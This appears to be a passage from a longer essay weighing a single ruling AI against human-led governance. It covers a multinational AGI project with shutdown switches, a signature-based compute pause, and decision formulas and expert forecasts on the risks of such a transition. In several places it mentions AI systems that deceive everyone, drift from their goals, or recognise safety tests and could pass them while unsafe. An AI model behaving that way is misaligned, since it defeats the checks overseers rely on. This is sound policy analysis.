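People could lose influence even if no AI broke a rule. Suppose one company waits a day for human approval of each decision while a competitor lets its AI decide at once. If speed wins customers, the cautious company has to copy its rival or shrink. Armies and governments would face similar pressure. Human officials might keep the right to overrule their AI systems but find that they could never use it without falling too far behind their rivals. A single authority could prevent this by imposing the same delay on everyone. Rules within one country would help, but they would not remove the pressure from faster competitors abroad.

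### A multinational project

Governments could build advanced AI together, so that no country controlled it alone. In the research note *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, whether or not anyone planned it.

MacAskill argues that a project that knows how to align its AI must decide whose instructions settle unclear cases, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If AI then improves itself fast enough, the board might soon command a superintelligence that could run nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Unless others stopped it in time, the project would decide what happened to everyone else, including whether to share its power. MacAskill calls this scenario speculative, and it depends on a very large and concentrated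 jump in AI progress.

He thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could take it over first. A single government would be harder to restrain, though other countries could threaten war or cut off its chip supply. A multinational project could be even harder to restrain, since it might include every country needed to make the chips. It could therefore be more likely than a national project to rule the world, but less likely to become a dictatorship, because its members could resist any one government that tried to take over.

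For this reason, MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies with an interim mandate. Members would renegotiate the terms after a few years, when AI might help them design something better. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, partly so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. The shares would differ, because equal shares would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans. But fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed.

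MacAskill prefers democracies to a worldwide body partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. He also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. He also argues that replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters greatly increases the diversity of values, while including the rest of humanity adds much less. He may be right about diversity, but his argument doesn't give the billions of people left out any reason to feel safe.

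In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes a detailed plan for such a project, modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began in 1964 under interim terms. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Permanent terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

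The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be proportional to shares, so the United States could win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block a major decision alone, and could pass one with the support of the other eight founders, since together they would hold 67 per cent of the votes.

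Companies would have no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 per cent and only the other shares counted, the American share of the votes would rise to 52/77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass major decisions alone. MacAskill also wants two-thirds of the founders to agree, which would stop the United States from deciding alone, but his draft treaty mentions only the share of votes.

The project would also have physical checks. Half its data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders would have access to switches that could shut them down. If each founder had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of using its switch by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be about 17 per cent a year. That risk may be acceptable while human governments can manage without the AI, but a mistaken shutdown would be much more dangerous if the AI were already guarding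 against attack.

Each founder would also hold part of the model's encrypted weights. Shamir's Secret Sharing is one way to arrange this. For example, if any two holders should be able to recover a secret number, each gets a different point on a sloping line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and the number, but one point alone reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. More complicated curves can require three or more holders. Splitting the weights would protect a stored model, but the project would have to put them together to run it, and someone might steal or misuse them then.

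The project could stop its members from building models that help attackers make pathogens, and its draft treaty defines a safe model partly as one that doesn't give such help. It would not inspect laboratories or remove nuclear weapons unless it became a world government. Before then, it could alarm Russia and China. MacAskill wants outsiders to share in the benefits and receive credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Outsiders would have the same reason to doubt these assurances that any state has to doubt a rising rival's promises. The project's own members could have similar trouble if a majority refused to give up the interim arrangement.

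MacAskill has become more hesitant about the project since proposing it, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI self-improvement will have limited effects and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. He also worries that the project would be bureaucratic and would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would. Adoption looks unlikely under a president who opposes global regulation. The allies have some influence, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines, and a shock could change opinion quickly. But few leaders currently seem to believe that superintelligence is close enough to justify such a treaty.

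### An enforcer with few powers

An enforcer with a short list of prohibitions does not have to be a superintelligence. Buterin has described one with power only over computers. If weaker rules proved inadequate, he would favour a global "soft pause", in which the most powerful AI hardware would need weekly signatures from several international bodies to keep running. According to Bitcoinist, the bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two by withholding their signatures.

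How well this worked would depend on details such as how many signatures were required. Suppose three bodies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing to sign in any week because of a strike, a hack or a political dispute. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is 79 per cent. If any two signatures are enough, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, but two bodies could then keep the machines running over the third's objections.

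A soft pause could delay dangerous AI, including models that might help to design a pathogen, but it would do nothing about existing nuclear weapons. If a superintelligence removed all nuclear weapons and prevented anyone from rebuilding them, it would end false alarms, unauthorised launches and nuclear first strikes. States could still fight conventional wars, perhaps more readily without the fear of nuclear retaliation. Engineered pathogens are harder to cover with a short list of prohibitions because of the surveillance needed to prevent them entirely.

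Even an AI that enforced only a ban on nuclear weapons might not stay limited to that role. To enforce the ban against an unwilling great power, it would need enough force to defeat that country's army, and it could use the same force for other purposes. It would also have to stop people from building a rival AI that could disable it, which would mean policing advanced computing everywhere. People would also want to extend the ban to new weapons as they discovered them.

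Human inspectors have already needed wider powers for similar reasons. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors mainly checked the sites that governments declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger inspection rules in 1997. Countries could decide whether to accept those rules, but they would not be able to refuse a ruling AI that concluded it needed more access.

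The best way to limit an enforcer is probably to restrict what it can physically do. A chip that stops working without the right signatures can't arrest anyone or invade a country, whatever the people who control it want. If an AI commands drones and surveillance networks, people have to trust it to use them only for its assigned task. They can enforce its limits if they can switch it off, but a government that wants nuclear weapons may try to seize the switch. Without an off switch, the AI's limits depend entirely on its alignment.

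A nuclear enforcer seems the least likely of these arrangements to be agreed on, because every nuclear-armed state would have to give up its arsenal or lose it by force. Controlling the largest AI computers would require smaller concessions and be easier to verify, since there are relatively few of them and they use enormous amounts of electricity. But the United States and China would still have to cooperate. They have agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious AI incidents and, according to Bessent, to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have announced no limits on the computers either may build.

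## How the options can be compared

Trying to create a single ruling AI means accepting a large risk once in the hope of a smaller risk every year afterwards. Human-led governance avoids the one-off risk, but the yearly risk remains. A short formula can be used to compare the two, but the result depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. Even people who agreed on every figure could still make different choices.

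### One-off risk against yearly risk

Let *q* be the transition risk, which covers every way the attempt could end in catastrophe, including failed alignment and war. Let *T* be a number of years, *h*₀ the annual risk under human-led governance, and *h*₁ the annual risk under the AI. The earlier formula used *q* and *T* with different meanings.

If the annual risks stay constant, the chance of getting through *T* years of human-led governance without a catastrophe is exp(−*h*₀*T*), where exp(*x*) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. Under the AI the chance is (1 − *q*) × exp(−*h*₁*T*), because the world must first survive the attempt. The AI therefore lowers the total risk only if

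*q* < 1 − exp(−(*h*₀ − *h*₁)*T*).

If the AI removed the yearly risk completely, the right-hand side would equal the total risk people would have run over those years by governing themselves. The attempt would then reduce risk overall only if it were less dangerous than that total.

The nuclear experts' median forecast was a 5 per cent chance by 2045 of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people. Over about 21 years, that implies an annual risk of about 0.24 per cent. With *h*₁ = 0 and *T* = 50, *q* must be below about 11.5 per cent. If better policy halved the annual risk, as the experts thought six measures together could, the limit would be about 5.9 per cent. If the superforecasters' forecast of 1 per cent is used instead of the experts' 5 per cent, the limit is about 2.4 per cent. The table gives the limit on *q* for other periods.

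| Annual risk under human-led governance | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (0.24%) | 2.4% | 11.5% | 21.7% | 91% |
| Experts, halved by better policy (0.12%) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 11.5% | 71% |
| Superforecasters (0.05%) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 38% |

These figures are illustrative and cover only nuclear war. They also show why supporters of a ruling AI tend to think in terms of centuries, while sceptics think in terms of decades. Over 1,000 years, even a very dangerous attempt to build one seems worthwhile, but only if we assume that people will never make nuclear war less likely by other means.

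A ruling AI would probably pose some risk each year, for example because its goals might drift. If this annual risk, *h*₁, were 0.1 per cent, the experts' limit over 50 years would fall from 11.5 to 7 per cent, or to 1.1 per cent with better human policy. On the superforecasters' figure, the same AI would be more dangerous than human governments every year, so even a perfectly safe transition would not justify putting it in charge.

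The formula also assumes that people who keep power would never build a superintelligence. Suppose instead that they would build one in ten years, and that any superintelligence that succeeds ends the nuclear risk. If hasty rivals would build the later one, with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, an attempt today would lower the total risk as long as its own *q* was below about 27 per cent. If a careful project would build it, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, *q* today would have to be below about 7 per cent. The belief that superintelligence is inevitable therefore supports hurrying only if a later attempt would be more dangerous, or at least not much safer.

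*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to when superintelligence should be built. The author guesses that one built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something comparably permanent, and that each year of alignment research would cut this by one percentage point. Delay is then worthwhile as long as it adds less than about one point a year of other existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century, which gives almost no reason to hurry. The author considers the best argument for speed to be that people may soon face other dangerous inventions, such as synthetic biology, that they would handle badly without a superintelligence's help.

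More exactly, another year's delay lowers the total risk if *q* falls in that year by more than *h*₀ × (1 − *q*), assuming the AI would bring no yearly risk of its own. On the author's figures, if other dangers add 1.5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 17 years, when *q* has fallen to 1/3. If other dangers add only the experts' 0.24 per cent a year, the best time is after the full 50 years, when *q* reaches zero. Both results assume that research makes steady progress, which is a guess.

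These calculations treat all catastrophes as equally bad, but a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, while most nuclear wars would leave survivors. The nuclear experts in the 2022 tournament estimated a 0.55 per cent chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 and an 8 per cent chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity. If an AI removed all of this risk, someone who cared only about preventing extinction should accept an attempt to build it only if the attempt had less than a 0.55 per cent chance of causing extinction. Someone who considered all disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity equally bad could accept up to an 8 per cent chance of one. The biological experts estimated a 3 per cent chance that engineered pathogens would kill that many people over the same period. If the AI removed that risk too, the acceptable chance would rise to about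 10.8 per cent, assuming the two risks are independent.

### Where the figures come from

Nobody can measure *q* or *h*₁, because nobody has put a superintelligence in charge of anything. History provides some evidence about *h*₀. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of an event next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of years in which it happened and *n* is the number of years on record. There were no nuclear attacks in the 80 years from 1946 to 2025, so the rule gives 1/82, or 1.2 per cent. A common variant, (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1), gives 0.6 per cent. The two estimates differ only because they start from different assumptions. Both also include attacks far smaller than the catastrophe the experts had in mind.

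Historical analogy is even weaker for *q*. The first atomic bomb is a fair analogy for a race between states, but no earlier invention could have ruled the people who made it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with a historical precedent and discusses their similarities and differences. Such comparisons can help identify dangers to look for, but not estimate how likely they are.

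Chin also traces each risk step by step. In the biological case, a model with dangerous capabilities is the hazard, the release of a weapon is the event, and mass death is the consequence. A similar exercise could compare forms of government by following one crisis, say a hidden weapons laboratory, under human inspectors, a minimal enforcer and a sovereign AI. This would show where each arrangement could intervene and what powers it would need. However, a detailed scenario often seems more believable than a vague one even though it is less likely. A story with ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, has only about a 35 per cent chance of coming true.

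Conditional forecasts put numbers on such steps by estimating how likely one event is if another has already happened. Kwong and colleagues used the answers from their workshops on nuclear crises to calculate the chance of all-out nuclear war. Small disagreements about each step grow quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. A participant who gives each of five steps a 10 per cent chance gets an overall chance of 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step 1 per cent gets 1 in 10 billion.

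The actual disagreements were far larger. If one of the crises with China started afresh every second, one participant's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, and another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Participants said they were very uncertain about how a crisis would unfold, but on average each gave a 70 to 75 per cent chance that an all-out war would follow the one path they thought most likely. In every scenario the group named at least five different most likely paths, so many participants must have been overconfident. Nuclear specialists and general forecasters did not differ systematically in how likely they thought escalation was.

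Such answers barely help to estimate *h*₀, but they can help people reduce it. The participants' figures implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary's nuclear alert would come before the crisis had killed another 100 people. Kwong and colleagues therefore recommend more work on preventing early alerts, advice that holds whether the overall risk is large or tiny. In a similar exercise on a single ruling AI, participants could estimate the chances that rivals would attack a leading project, that the finished system would be aligned if they did not, and that it would stay aligned. People who disagreed about *q* would at least learn which step they disagreed about.

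A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a related method to list the barriers that would have to fail, including alignment, testing, containment, government oversight and last-minute intervention. They decline to estimate a probability of extinction, and point out that evidence for one step in a disaster is not evidence for the rest.

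Their caution is reasonable because, as with the three reviewers earlier, most of the danger may come from a single cause that defeats every barrier at once, such as an AI clever enough to deceive everyone. Nobody knows how to estimate the chance of that. A fault tree is therefore more useful for finding these shared causes than for calculating the overall probability.

Wargames can reveal options and misunderstandings that a forecaster would miss. They can't supply probabilities, because the designers choose the crisis and the rules, and the AI players described earlier behaved very differently when the rules or the objective changed. A more useful design would give randomly chosen teams the same crisis with an AI as adviser, as an enforcer with a veto, or as ruler. It would need many games, because luck could easily explain the difference if three games out of ten ended in nuclear war under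 one arrangement and one out of ten under another.

### A panel of 272 experts

A Delphi study asks a panel the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers share the members' answers and reasons anonymously, and members may change their answers. This clears up misunderstandings and makes it harder for an eminent member to sway the rest. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

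The panel considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. For each risk, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average chance of a catastrophe for four of the most severe risks.

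| Risk | Business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With practical measures, five stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

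The percentages are high partly because the definition is broad. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, losses of more than 100 billion dollars, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Someone who carelessly applied the formula above to the panel's 21.5 per cent over 50 years would conclude that trying to build a ruling AI was worthwhile at any *q* below 91 per cent. They would be accepting a likely loss of control over the whole world to avoid what might be a financial loss.

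Adding the 24 figures together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that chance separately. The panel was also unlikely to be typical. Some members volunteered, which may have attracted the most worried people, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Members rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

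The estimates for concentration of power are the most relevant, because a single ruling AI could make that danger worse. The panel thought practical measures would cut this risk by about 7 percentage points, less than the 10 points for competition between developers. One member argued that the companies building AI are best placed to capture its benefits, and so become steadily harder to dislodge. The estimates are modest evidence that experts expect human-led measures to help, but nobody asked the panel how a ruling AI would compare. It's also hard to say which measures would help, because Saeri and colleagues described them only briefly and panellists may have imagined different ones.

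### Growth after an AI takeover

Economists have approached the problem by asking how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for greater wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume that one AI takes over the important decisions and that nobody can reverse this, which is close to the arrangement under comparison here. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. They calculate it as

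*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, *p*₂ the chance that it takes over, and *p*₃ the chance that it is misaligned. *p*₄ is the chance that an AI that starts with good goals can't correct them as it learns more or the world changes. If the AI is certain to arrive and take over, and *p*₃ and *p*₄ are both 10 per cent, the total risk is 19 per cent. Misalignment alone accounts for 10 per cent, so an aligned ruler's inability to revise its understanding of what people need could nearly double the risk.

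Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover because human managers and officials would slow the economy down, so competition would push them aside. They assume the economy would grow by 1.75 per cent a year if people stayed in charge, and by roughly 20 to 30 per cent if AI took control. They then calculate what chance of immediate extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth. With 30 per cent growth and future welfare discounted by 1 per cent a year, the planner would accept a chance of about 69 per cent under one assumption about risk aversion and 0.0007 per cent under another.

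The gap comes from different assumptions about how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already well off. Under the first, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit, so enormous growth can make up for an enormous risk. Under the second, welfare is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level. Welfare can never exceed 1, so once people are comfortable, further growth adds little.

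The 0.0007 per cent figure also depends on how rich people are at the start. The published results hold only if people begin at about 47,000 times subsistence, where welfare is already within 0.002 per cent of its maximum. If they began at 50 times subsistence, the acceptable risk would be about 0.7 per cent, which is still low but more than 900 times as high. Neither the 69 per cent nor the 0.0007 per cent is therefore a firm guide to policy.

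More importantly for this comparison, the main calculation includes the wealth a ruling AI might bring but leaves out every cause of extinction except AI, including the wars and plagues a ruling AI might prevent. If human-led governance carried a 0.01 per cent annual risk of extinction that the AI would remove, even the cautious planner would accept about a 1 per cent chance of extinction from the AI. For people who already live comfortably, nearly all the value of a ruling AI would come from safety, and the case for it would depend on the same *h*₀ as before.

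The planner's attitude to time can produce odd results too. In a separate calculation, the less cautious planner would choose rapid growth even if it were certain to end in extinction after about 85 years. The more cautious planner would accept that bargain only if extinction were about 1,186 years away. Many people would think it monstrous to end humanity in order to enrich one or two generations, and anyone who agrees has reason to distrust the larger estimates of acceptable risk.

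### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. People now have an average of about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance *x* of killing everybody, increases life expectancy if

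(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or if *x* is below about 97 per cent. In Bostrom's general version, the limit is 1 − *q*₀*m*₁/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the annual chances of dying before and after a successful launch and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure the quality of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years and made life no better, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the limit would be 67 per cent.

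The 97 per cent figure is based on life expectancy and doesn't mean that such a gamble would be acceptable. Bostrom also considers a preference for earlier years, aversion to risk and the possibility of waiting, which greatly affect the result. Discounting future years by 3 per cent annually, his middle assumption, lowers the limit in the simple launch-or-never case from 97 to about 44 per cent, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future.

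If launch can be delayed, the best time to launch depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom finds that an early launch is favoured when progress is very fast, because the danger is soon small, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers can study the actual system. Many of his cases therefore favour what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the required capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

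People would choose different launch dates for superintelligence. The old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch, and Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off usually shortens the best delay. But if medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, people could reasonably wait decades for safer AI. His main cases give this possibility too little weight, because AI tools under human control may also produce new treatments.

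The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says his models don't settle policy. In presenting the paper online, he explains that he had also planned to look for the timing that minimises existential risk, but set this aside for possible later work. This is a large omission, because someone who counts the loss of all future generations would accept far less risk than someone who counts only the years of people now living. The models also cover the launch of any kind of superintelligence, and most of the benefit comes from medicine, which doesn't require the AI to rule anyone.

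### Choosing without reliable odds

Analysts call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. The table shows how three ways of choosing can lead to three different decisions. Its main entries are the chances, out of 100, of avoiding a catastrophe over some long period. The figures for immediate handover and human-led governance come from the invented example used earlier. For waiting, suppose there is a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe in the meantime, and that tests always pass a safe AI and catch an unsafe one three times in four. If the tests catch an unsafe AI, people go on governing.

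| Option | If the AI would be safe | If the AI would fail | Average with a 5% chance of failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over power now | 98 | 0 | 93.1 | 80 |
| Keep human-led governance for good | 80 | 80 | 80 | 18 |
| Wait, test and then decide | 92 | 60 | 90.4 | 20 |

**Expected value** means choosing the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing, an immediate handover has the best average. Above about 9 per cent, waiting does, and above about 37 per cent, permanent human-led governance does. The rule is sound when people can estimate the chance of failure to within a few points, which nobody can do for a superintelligence.

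**Minimising the worst regret** does not require probabilities. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. Handing over power to an AI that fails produces a regret of 80, because human-led governance would have scored 80 and the handover scores 0. Keeping human-led governance when the AI would have been safe produces a regret of 18. This is the smallest worst-case regret of any option, so the rule favours permanent human-led governance, narrowly ahead of waiting.

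Minimax regret ignores probability, which is also a weakness. It would rule out the handover even if the AI had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. The result can also change when the available options do. If tests caught nine out of ten unsafe AIs, waiting would score 72 in the case where the AI would fail. Waiting's largest regret would then drop to 8, making it the best option under the rule.

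**Keeping options open** means preferring a choice that people can reverse if they learn something new. This favours waiting over the other two options, since people can't take power back from an AI that nobody can overrule, and a truly permanent ban would prevent them from using a safe one. Waiting has a slightly lower average outcome than handing over power at a 5 per cent chance of failure, but it gives people time to discover whether the 5 per cent estimate was wrong.

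The value of that room depends on how much people can learn. In one of Bostrom's models, an AI starts with a 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, each equally likely, so the average is 50 per cent. The chance of failing a safety test equals the AI's true risk. If the system isn't improved between tests, one pass lowers the average estimate to about 20 per cent, two passes lower it to about 12, and a single failure raises it to about 80. Bostrom therefore recommends a policy that responds to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. He assumes that an AI can't fool the tests, but current AI systems sometimes recognise when developers are testing them. If an unsafe AI passed as often as a safe one, the estimate would stay at 50 per cent however many tests it took.

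Waiting also keeps the option open only if other developers wait too. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or computing power might build up and cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities when the pause ended. A temporary halt could become a permanent ban, and the authority that enforced it could become oppressive. These are reasons to design a pause carefully. Some of them are also reasons to fear a ruling AI, because an authority strong enough to stop every unapproved AI project in the world would be dangerous whether people or machines ran it.

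Even people who accept the same rule and the same probabilities may choose differently if a failed AI would leave humanity alive under a permanent tyranny. In a simplified example, a safe and free future scores 100, extinction scores 0, every other catastrophe counts as extinction, and the AI has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If failure means extinction, waiting has the highest average score, at 85.6, compared with 80 for human-led governance and 78.4 for an immediate handover.

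Now suppose that failure means tyranny. Someone who rates life under it at 50 should narrowly prefer an immediate handover, which averages 88.4 against 88.0 for waiting. Someone who rates it at −150, far worse than extinction, should keep human-led governance for good, since waiting averages 78.6 and an immediate handover only 48.4. Waiting is the best choice for anyone who rates it between about −119 and 47, which includes anyone who thinks it roughly as bad as extinction.
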